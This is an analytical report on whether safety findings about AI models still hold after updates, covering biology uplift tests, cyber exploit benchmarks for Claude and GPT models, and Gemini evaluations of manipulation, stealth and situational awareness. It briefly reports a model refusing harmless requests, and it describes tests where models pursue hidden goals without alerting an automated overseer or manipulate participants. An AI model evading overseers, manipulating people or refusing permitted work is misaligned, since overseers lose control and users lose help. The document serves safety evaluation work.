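At the time, a model reached Google DeepMind's CBRN capability threshold if it could significantly help an actor with few resources use dual-use scientific protocols, and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Researchers call this increase, measured against the same actor working without generative AI, uplift.

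Google DeepMind gave Deep Think multiple-choice questions from three public benchmarks. The first was an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio helped build to measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work with viruses. The second was LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, which has questions on faulty protocols, DNA sequences and cloning (planning how to assemble pieces of DNA). The third was WMDP, which has a chemistry section as well as the biology questions O'Brien and colleagues used in their filtering experiments. Google DeepMind ran each benchmark 100 times with the answer choices shuffled and averaged the results. Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on all three.

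How much a higher score means depends on the benchmark. Analysts at the research institute Epoch AI write in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that WMDP questions often resemble a science quiz more than real tasks. They also consider the two benchmarks other than the virology test largely saturated, meaning that models already score so close to the maximum that they can gain few points however much they improve.

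The virology test is much harder. Epoch AI notes that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% on a later version of the test than the one Google DeepMind used, according to OODA Loop's *AI outsmarts virus experts in the lab raising biohazard fears*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had therefore already outscored specialists on this kind of question while its developer placed it below the alert threshold. That is consistent with the usual reasoning about proxy tasks, which the company also applies to these questions: an attacker would need the information they cover, but would also need much else.

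The company also asked the model open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics and had specialists assess the answers. On prompts used with earlier models, Deep Think's answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than theirs. They still did not consistently help a user through the steps where an attack is most likely to stall. The company had reached nearly the same conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro. For chemistry, the company relied on the multiple-choice questions and outside testers, so the evidence is thinner.

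A further exercise with 15 experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside, changed the judgement. The experts worked through chosen scenarios as an attacker with few resources, then estimated how much the model would raise the chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind cites this exercise, together with the model's general abilities, as the main reason for deciding that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

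Outside testers were more reserved. In their interim results, they found better planning and some usable technical detail, but also errors that only an expert would notice. The company concluded it needed more evidence to decide whether Deep Think had reached the capability threshold itself. It released the model with extra safeguards, including usage monitoring and measures to block dangerous answers.

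When a model tests below an alert threshold, Google DeepMind relies on that result until its next regular round of tests. It had done so for CBRN risks with Gemini 2.5 Pro versions up to 17 June. Deep Think came out about six weeks later, on 1 August, and the company could not rule out that it had reached the capability threshold. It knew this only because it had noticed "exceptional differences" from earlier models and run the full tests again. A developer who had looked only at the subjects of the new training would probably have kept the June finding.

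### Causes other than the mathematics training

The case does not establish that mathematics training raised Deep Think's biology scores, because other things changed too, most obviously the use of parallel thinking. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the later Deep Think mode as an optional setting that improves problem-solving while the model is answering. If extra computation produced most of the gain, Gemini 2.5 Pro may already have had much of the ability. Brown's argument from the previous section would then apply, and the June result would be incomplete because the testers had not used enough computation.

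The IMO scores are slight evidence against that explanation. Deep Think scored 60.7% with one attempt at each problem, while the other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 31.6%, used a best-of-32 procedure. More attempts alone did not close the gap. However, a single attempt by Deep Think already contains several lines of thought, and extra computation may affect olympiad proofs differently from questions about laboratory protocols. Google DeepMind could separate the causes in biology by running Gemini 2.5 Pro through the same parallel procedure with the same amount of computation, or by testing Deep Think with the procedure switched off, but it reports neither comparison.

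The evaluation had also changed. Google DeepMind ran the expert exercise specially for Deep Think, and it credits its "evolving evaluations process" with making it better at finding areas of significant uplift. The experts compared Deep Think with web searches, not with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their findings provide little evidence about $\Delta$, the change caused by the update. The same 15 people might also have found substantial uplift in some stages had they examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company had already seen incremental uplift from that model when comparing its answers with searches of open sources.

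A change in refusals is a less likely explanation. On automated safety tests, Deep Think broke the company's content rules less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it sometimes refused harmless requests, which would, if anything, have lowered its biology scores. The company also ran the capability tests before adding the new safeguards. It tested a preliminary version with a slightly different thinking prompt but did not believe this affected the findings.

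The multiple-choice scores are the best evidence of a real change, because the company tested both models on the same kinds of questions. The update, or the way Deep Think uses computation, raised the scores. Not knowing the cause is a problem for a researcher measuring transfer, but it matters much less to a developer deciding whether to retest, because users got the training and the parallel thinking together.

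### The revised judgement in November 2025

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not met the capability threshold, but the report does not present that analysis. If so, an inability claim carried over from Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been right about the capability threshold but wrong about the alert threshold.

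By then the company had redefined the threshold as uplift to actors with low to medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". It wanted to assess the harm a model would add in the real world, whereas it had previously concentrated on the model's abilities alone. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the new definition, although Deep Think had reached it under the old one. The test scores still suggest that Gemini 3 Pro was more capable in biology than Deep Think.

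Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, and the company highlights the model's improvement over Deep Think on the cloning questions. Its score on the virology test did not change significantly. This pattern fits the idea that missing knowledge can limit a score. Cloning questions supply much of the information the model needs to work out a sequence of steps, while troubleshooting a virology experiment depends more on hands-on experience. But Gemini 3 Pro is a new generation of model, not a mathematics update to Deep Think, so the pattern is only suggestive.

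Experts who questioned Gemini 3 Pro found that it gave accurate answers that usually lacked the detail an attacker would need, and that it mostly helped by saving time. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that it could save time for people with technical training, but that it offered minimal help to people with less training and sometimes made things worse for them.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is the model card for an update to Gemini 3.6 Flash that the company describes as having "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". The update raised the score on LABBench2, a newer set of biology research tasks, from 76.1% to 82.1%. In the expert exercise, some participants obtained accurate and usable information throughout both attack scenarios, and the company decided that this model had also reached the alert threshold. It judged that the model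 was still below the capability threshold because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. The card does not report how Gemini 3.6 Flash did in the same exercise, so people outside the company again cannot tell how much the update contributed.

Google also advertises this kind of transfer. When it announced *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, a later version of the mode, it promoted strengths in science as well as in mathematics and competitive programming. A developer who expects better reasoning to help chemists and biologists has little reason to assume that it won't also help with dangerous chemistry and biology.

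### OpenAI's o1 compared with GPT-4o

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) makes a similar comparison between o1, which reasons at length before answering, and the older GPT-4o, which answers directly. The table shows how far o1 led GPT-4o.

| Test | Number of questions | o1's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 350 | 18 |
| ProtocolQA, written answers on faulty protocols | 108 | 8 |
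| Practical know-how of biologists, written answers | 50 | at least 11 |
| Nuclear engineering, multiple choice | 222 | 20 |

OpenAI reports these leads as percentages but appears to mean percentage points. On BioLP-Bench, another test of protocol troubleshooting, it reports leads of 13 to 16% over GPT-4o for models that scored between 33% and 36%. Subtracting each model's lead from its score gives about 20% for GPT-4o in each case.

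With 350 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 4 points, so an 18-point lead is very unlikely to be chance. With 108 questions, the standard error could be as high as 7 points, so an 8-point lead is weak evidence. Both models answered the same questions, which probably makes the true uncertainty smaller. Refusals do not explain the ProtocolQA result, since the version of o1 without the safety training also led GPT-4o, by 6 points.

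The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o is less controlled than Google DeepMind's, because the two models may differ in much besides reasoning training. Despite its gains, o1 scored below the average expert on BioLP-Bench and below the median expert on ProtocolQA. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Red Team* that its Claude models went within a year from trailing world-class experts on the Virology Capabilities Test to comfortably beating them. It describes biological knowledge growing as its models improved, but does not isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

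OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and gave it the same risk level as o1-preview, an earlier version. It judged that neither model enabled non-experts to create such a threat, because that requires hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. The tests in the table measured only the model's answers, so they could not show what a novice would achieve in a laboratory with those answers.

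### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The best evidence on that question is a randomized trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 people in the Boston area through eight weeks of laboratory work in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Gemini 2.5 series, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

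Access to the models made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with access (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. That difference just missed statistical significance, but it was larger and significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

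These results weaken the link between test scores and danger. Trial participants with models that outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test finished the central tasks no more often than people using search engines. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if people learn laboratory know-how mainly from demonstrations. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, published by AI Frontiers, takes the opposing view, arguing that the test's focus on laboratory problems appears to answer doubts about whether high scores have practical value.

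This gives some support to a developer who wants to keep an old claim about novices. If all the help from mid-2025 models, including any gains from reasoning training, raised success by only a modest factor, a few more points on a multiple-choice test are unlikely to change much by themselves.

That support is limited because the trial was too small. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to complete the central tasks. At the much lower actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, which is consistent with no help from the models and also with enough help to worry a safety tester. The study also didn't test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for advice. Hong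 and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial compared people with and without models, not an older model with an updated one, and the researchers do not list Deep Think among the models they provided. It also tested only novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that people without basic knowledge cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, which is consistent with what outside testers found for Gemini 3 Pro. A biology graduate might gain far more from the same model. An update can therefore make an inability claim false for trained people while it remains true for novices, so the developer has to specify whose abilities each claim covers.

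Google DeepMind used early results from what appears to be the same trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. It describes a randomized trial, coordinated by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, in which novices used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. It acknowledges that the results concern an earlier model but considers them a useful signal. Cloning is the weak point in applying these results to the newer model. In the trial, models frequently gave people wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning, and people using models asked for the correct materials about as often as people without them. But Gemini 3 Pro improved notably over Deep Think on cloning questions. If better planning on those questions means fewer wrong sequences in practice, the trial will underestimate how much Gemini 3 Pro would help a novice. Testing that would take another trial with the newer model.

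## Cyber attack skills after training on code: Claude Mythos Preview

The second premise of the carry-over argument is that the developer aimed the update at another subject. Google DeepMind did not list the subjects of Deep Think's extra training, so that case could not test the premise properly. Anthropic has been more specific about Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model announced on 7 April 2026. Because the model was so good at attacking software, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, to let them repair their systems before others had similar tools. Anthropic said it had not set out to teach the model these skills.

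### What Anthropic said about the training

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it to do something the software should not allow. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe Anthropic's tests of the model on both. They write that the company "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and call them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". In their view, the changes that made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

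If this is accurate, the second premise was true of Mythos Preview but gave no protection, because Anthropic was trying to improve the model's coding and it gained dangerous cyber attack skills as well.

However, with the word "explicitly" in it, the statement could be true even if the company's coding exercises included some on security, provided that nobody had added them to teach the model to attack. Text from the web also contains a great deal about hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's own.

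### How far the scores rose

A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In Anthropic's internal tests, Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at writing exploits on its own. A developer could have based an inability claim on that result.

Carlini and colleagues repeated one of those tests on Mythos Preview, using since-repaired vulnerabilities in Firefox 147. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on five levels, the highest being complete control of the program. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 known vulnerabilities that university researchers had assembled with help from several AI companies.

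The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 | Anthropic |
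| Open-source programs, complete control | 0 | 10 | Anthropic |
| ExploitGym, successes within two hours each | 15 | 157 | Anthropic |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 | AISI |
| The Last Ones, complete runs out of 10 | 0 | 3 | AISI |

Mythos Preview also succeeded in 73% of attempts at AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

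Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete working exploit the next morning. The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues concerns novices like these. An anecdote about a software company's staff is much weaker evidence than a trial, but it points directly against an inability claim about such users.

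The ratios in the table exaggerate the change in underlying ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who objects that steady progress looks like a sudden jump if a test counts only tasks above a certain difficulty. Alexander notes that scores on CyBench, an older set of security challenges, had already climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. On the simulated network attack, which gives credit for partial progress, the rise from 16 steps to 22 is large but not extraordinary.

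Small gains in reliability at each step can still greatly raise the chance of completing a whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model got through each with probability $q$, independently of the others, its chance of finishing would be $q^{32}$. A model that finishes 30% of its runs would need $q \approx 0.963$, and one that finishes 60% would need only $q \approx 0.984$. Real steps differ in difficulty, but general improvements, such as fewer careless errors and better recovery from mistakes, could similarly turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds without teaching it anything about security.

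Anthropic's claim covers both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but the evidence for a jump is stronger for exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public results and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, mostly on tests of exploit development, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It judged the size of the advance in finding vulnerabilities unclear. Large organisations did report many more serious vulnerabilities after the release, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Earlier models may therefore already have been good at finding vulnerabilities but lacked the ability to exploit them.

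AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a higher limit would probably have raised its scores.

### The pace of change and the version that was tested

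AISI also tracks the length of security task that the best models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), its February estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time with at most 2.5 million tokens each. If the length doubles every $d$ months, it grows in $m$ months by a factor of

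$$2^{m/d}.$$

Over a year, this gives a factor of about 2.8 at the older rate and 5.9 at the newer one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they mark a faster trend or an isolated jump. Its test suite could no longer measure them well, because it contains only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI compares its estimate with a figure of 4.2 months, which it derives from the research nonprofit METR's data on software engineering, a set of skills it calls "related to cyber, but broader". The rates are similar, as one would expect if the same improvements were driving both. But they would also be similar if companies were training hard on both at once, so the similarity cannot show which explanation is right.

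AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy of the weights saved later in training). This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems that the earlier version had failed to complete. Ten runs are too few to be confident that the difference on The Last Ones is real, but the Cooling Tower result strengthens the case that the newer version was better. AISI concludes that a model can become notably more capable without a new release. If a developer claims that a model lacks an ability but names only the product, and not the checkpoint that testers used, the claim may therefore cover weights that nobody tested.

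### Other explanations for the jump

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview for cyberattack skills, but it has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check this. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on cyberattack tasks. He labels the piece highly speculative and written without inside information, and he does not mention Anthropic's statement.

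He argues that cyberattacks suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards almost perfectly, because devising an attack is far harder than having a program check whether it worked, and because there is plenty of real software to practise on. Anthropic already had the necessary testing environments from its software engineering work and safety tests. The scores also look to him like the result of targeted practice, because security improved enormously, coding substantially and other areas less, and in his experience sharp rises in one skill usually come from work on that skill.

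The critic Gary Marcus, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, similarly called the model "tuned to particular things" and said that it was no better at biology than its predecessor. The unevenness is less clear than he suggests, since the score on LAB-Bench's questions about figures in biology papers rose from 75.1% to 89%, above the 77% of human experts. One would also expect spillover to produce uneven gains, because training on code should help more with security than with biology.

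Millidge's account matters for testing even if he is wrong about Mythos Preview. He thinks models have a lot of unused capacity that reinforcement learning brings out quickly, and that existing open models could reach similar attack skills within a year with the right training environments. If so, a tester who had trained Opus 4.6 on exploit tasks might have found much more ability than its near-zero score suggested. The first premise of the carry-over argument, that elicitation was adequate, would then have failed along with the second.

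Size is a third possible cause. Mowshowitz describes Mythos as larger than Anthropic's Opus models and attributes its lead over the trend partly to Anthropic having learned how to train a model that large usefully. Millidge guesses that it has ten trillion weights or more. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* adds that Anthropic trained it on a new generation of chips. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, which is consistent with a larger model but does not prove it. In a model card passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says it is withholding details of the underlying advance because they are sensitive.

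A larger network also learns more during pretraining, including about security, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training on code. Anthropic could separate them by post-training two copies of the same pretrained network, one with the coding tasks and one without, and testing both on exploits.

The explanations have different implications for a developer who wants to keep relying on an old result. If general training in code and reasoning produced the skills, the second premise was true, but the third, that such training has little effect elsewhere, was badly wrong. If Anthropic trained on attack tasks, the second premise was false. If the skills came mostly from the model's size, the case is poor evidence about updates, because developers who train an existing model further do not usually enlarge it.

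### Claude Opus 5, a model that Anthropic kept away from security tasks

Claude Opus 5, a later model, is a better test because Anthropic's statement about its training is firmer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) states that the company "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with the previous version, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 attributes any cyber skill the model has to general improvement. Anthropic tested the model with its security safeguards off, so changes in what those safeguards block do not explain the results below.

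| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash (%) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with complete control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage operations (%) | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 |

Mythos 5 succeeds Mythos Preview. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. OSS-Fuzz is a newer version of Anthropic's test on open-source programs. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a series of dependent stages.

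Opus 5 improved on every test, and on two of them it went from a handful of exploits to around a hundred. AISI tested an early version, which completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 runs, and judged it about as capable as the Mythos models of attacking small, weakly secured networks. If Anthropic's account is right, an inability claim about exploits was true of Opus 4.8 but stopped being true after a general upgrade that deliberately avoided the field.

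This is still not a controlled experiment. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the number of weights, the architecture or the training methods. Opus 5 costs the same per token as Opus 4.8, which suggests a similar size, but its knowledge extends to May 2026, so Anthropic may have pretrained it from scratch. The training data also included text written by other models, which Anthropic does not identify. A model can acquire a stronger model's abilities by learning from its solutions, as a Qwen model trained by DeepSeek did in the experiments described earlier.

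The starting point may also be unusually low. Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, according to its *Claude Opus 4.7*. If any of that work carried over into Opus 4.8, part of Opus 5's gain could be the return of a suppressed ability.

The comparison with Mythos 5 gives some support to Millidge. Anthropic rates Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some, and the two are nearly equal at finding vulnerabilities. Yet Mythos 5 wrote 221 Firefox exploits, while Opus 5 wrote 131. If general ability determined skill at exploitation, the gap should be smaller. Mythos 5 must have some other advantage, which could be its size or training closer to attack work.

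### What other companies and testers have said

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a comparable explanation of the cyber gains in its 2026 models. For OpenAI, the closest is a statement in AISI's report on GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI said that if offensive skill is emerging as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* omits the "if" and presents the by-product explanation as AISI's view.

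GPT-5.5 did about as well as the early version of Mythos Preview, and it completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. Two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, so the cause is less likely to be specific to Anthropic. It could be better general reasoning or both companies choosing to train on security tasks.

### A test based on shared skills

The working definition of an untouched claim considers only the subject label on the update's data and tasks. That label is not enough for programming, because software development and cyber attacks share skills. Developers routinely find faults, work out when they occur and check theories by running the program, and attackers do the same. Anthropic acknowledges this overlap in its safeguards for Opus 5, which let all users search source code for vulnerabilities because finding bugs is a core part of writing secure software, but block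 exploit writing.

A stricter test would compare the skills that the harmful task requires with the skills that the update gives the model practice in, whatever subject the practice comes from. The developer could list the required skills from a map of the paths an attacker might take, which the Frontier Model Forum already advises companies to make and use to design evaluations. It would then work out which of those skills the old version was too weak in to do the task. The claim is unaffected only if the update gave the model no practice in those weak skills.

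Suppose the harmful task has several parts, and the model gets through part $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the rest. Its chance of completing the whole task is

$$P = \prod_i p_i.$$

Let $U$ be the set of parts that draw on skills the update practised. Even if the update made the model perfect at all of them, $P$ could not exceed

$$P_{\max} = \prod_{i \notin U} p_i.$$

If the claim allows any success rate below $T$ and $P_{\max} < T$, the claim holds no matter how much the shared skills improve. Missing biological knowledge protects a claim in the same way when $k$ is below the threshold.

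Suppose a model finds a usable vulnerability in 80% of attempts, turns 2% of those into an exploit, and completes the rest of the attack in 50% of the remaining cases. Its overall success rate is 0.8%, and the developer claims the rate is below 5%. If coding practice improves only the first and last steps, $P_{\max}$ is 2% and the claim still holds. If coding practice instead raises the exploit rate to 40% and leaves the other steps unchanged, the overall rate becomes 16% and the claim is false.

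The answer depends on whether practice at coding counts as practice at writing exploits. The results for Opus 5 suggest that it does, even though the two skills have different labels. This may be because writing an exploit is a long piece of careful programming against unfamiliar code. Developers therefore cannot determine what belongs in $U$ from a list of skills. They need to measure how much each part improves after an update of that kind, or else treat every doubtful part as shared.

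The table applies the test to code and cyberattack, and to two other pairs of fields.

| Training subject and claim | Skills the training practises | Skills it probably leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Code, and a claim about cyberattack | Reading unfamiliar code, finding faults, using tools, working through long tasks | Avoiding detection, dealing with active defenders |
| Mathematics, and a claim about biological weapons | Calculation, keeping track of several hypotheses, checking | Specialist facts, laboratory technique |
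| Code, and a claim about automated AI research | Writing and speeding up programs, running experiments | Choosing research questions, judging which results to trust |

Code and cyberattack count as touched. The two skills in the right-hand column could still support a narrower claim, such as that a model cannot attack a well-defended network unnoticed, but AISI's simulations mostly leave out the defences needed to test it. In July, AISI reported that Opus 5 got through 22 of the 23 steps of a newer simulation with basic security measures, one more than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.

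For mathematics and biology, the answer depends, as it did for Larch, on whether missing knowledge or poor reasoning held the old version back. Opus 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on all of Anthropic's life sciences tests, gaining 10.2 points in organic chemistry, and improved significantly on the company's automated tests for chemical and biological risk. Anthropic also improved the model's scientific reasoning, so these gains cannot be attributed to training on mathematics or code alone. The company concluded that Opus 5 could not substitute for the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, based partly on evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this area.

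Code and AI research overlap the most, because many of the proxy tasks for AI research are programming tasks. Anthropic's include making a piece of numerical code run faster, speeding up the training of a small language model and writing a compiler. Opus 5 sped up the numerical code 449 times, compared with 372 times for Opus 4.7, and passed 81% of the complex compiler tests, compared with 70%. It has passed Anthropic's thresholds on all but two of these tasks, so the tasks can no longer show that the model is incapable. Anthropic now bases its claim that Opus 5 cannot automate its research on other evidence. Its staff use the model every day and do not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers, and the company sees no dramatic acceleration in its own progress. The claim concerns the skills in the right-hand column, which are much harder to test than programming.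 For such a claim, a developer should count any update in coding as training in AI research itself.

The shared-skills test is too strict if a single shared skill is enough to fail it. Every serious harmful task needs planning and the ability to recover from mistakes, and nearly every update improves both, so no claim would count as untouched. The test is less strict if the developer has to show only that the update did not train the skills that were holding the model back. For example, a model that fails because it has no access to laboratory technique does not become dangerous by planning better.

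A harder objection is that the test assumes a fixed list of parts, but a model that reasons better might choose a method that avoids the part it cannot do. The experts who drew up the list for the old version may not have thought of that method, and the calculation of $P_{\max}$ would then be falsely reassuring. The test is therefore better at showing that a claim needs retesting than at showing that it does not.

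## Manipulation, stealth and AI research skills across Gemini versions

The shared-skills test would be more useful if it could clear some claims as well as flag others. That would require some dangerous abilities to stay flat while reasoning improves, and someone to know beforehand which ones. Google DeepMind's reports on successive Gemini models are useful here because the company ran similar tests on several versions within a year. Manipulation and stealth barely changed. AI research skills and situational awareness (a model's grasp of the setting in which it is running) changed little in one update, then improved a great deal in the next.

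### What the tests measure

The manipulation test involves people. Google DeepMind recruited 610 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Some of them talked to a model that had instructions to win them over to a set position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. The researchers recorded each person's opinion before and after, and whether the person would sign a petition or donate. They report an odds ratio,

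$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}/(1-p_{\text{AI}})}{p_{\text{cards}}/(1-p_{\text{cards}})},$$

where $p_{\text{AI}}$ and $p_{\text{cards}}$ are the shares of people who changed in each group. If 20% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of the people who talked to the model did.

In the stealth tests, the model must pursue a hidden goal without making an automated overseer suspicious. The situational-awareness tests check whether it can work out facts about its setting, such as a limit on how much it can write, and act on them. RE-Bench measures AI research skill with engineering tasks that take a person several hours, and a score of 1 matches a human-written reference solution. The table's cyber results come from the 12 hardest capture-the-flag challenges in the company's "key skills" set, which are designed for experienced professionals.

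| Ability | 2.5 Pro | 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, highest odds ratio | No significant difference from 3 Pro | Not tested | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Stealth, challenges passed | Broadly similar to 3 Pro | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Similar to 3 Pro |
| Situational awareness, challenges passed | Broadly similar to 3 Pro | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 | Almost 100% success on three that no earlier model solved consistently; uneven on the rest |
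| AI research, RE-Bench average | Similar to 2.5 Deep Think | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Cyber, hard challenges solved | Fewer than 2.5 Deep Think | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 | Better than 3 Pro; Deep Think mode adds nothing |

The last column comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The company tested 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode on everything, and also tested it without that mode on cyber.

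### Changes in the tests between versions

The cyber row exaggerates the jump to 3 Pro. Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it gave Deep Think 50 attempts at each hard challenge but 3 Pro 75. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the extra 25 attempts alone would raise the solve rate from 64% to 78%. Google DeepMind also gave 3 Pro longer runs and extra tools, including web search, and acknowledges that this rules out a strict comparison. In the same report, it put the 2.5 models at 6 of 12, although Deep Think, the best of them in August, had solved 4. The rise from 6 to 11 is still too big to dismiss. However, 3 Pro completed none of 13 new challenges that each simulate a whole attack.

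The stealth score of 1 in 4 depends on an assumption, because Google DeepMind left out one of the original five challenges for Deep Think on the grounds that earlier models had passed it. The number of passes can also stay the same while performance on individual challenges improves or declines. Deep Think matched human performance on one stealth challenge and came close on another, while 3 Pro did much worse than the 2.5 models on one of the four. In situational awareness, 3 Pro made clear gains on two challenges but still passed 3 of 11.

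The rise on RE-Bench from 1.04 to 1.27 reflects both 3.1 Pro's further development and its use of Deep Think's parallel thinking. Much of the lead over the human reference comes from one task, in which the model cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, against 94 for the human solution, and scored 2. If the company again used the five tasks it gave 3 Pro and weighted them equally, the other four averaged about 1.09. The scoring is also generous because for most tasks it takes the best of 16 two-hour attempts, which suits a developer that can run many copies and keep the best result.

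Google DeepMind separated the effect of the model from that of its Deep Think mode only for cyber. 3.1 Pro without Deep Think was more capable than 3 Pro. Deep Think did not raise its ability further, even with a lot of computation, and did considerably worse once Google DeepMind accounted for cost. Noam Brown argues that ability depends on the budget, but here it also depended on how the model used that budget. Parallel thinking may suit a proof better than an intrusion, where the model has to act, see what happens and act again. A developer who saw only the Deep Think result might miss the model's improvement over 3 Pro and conclude that better reasoning does not affect cyber skills.

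### Reasoning and persuasion

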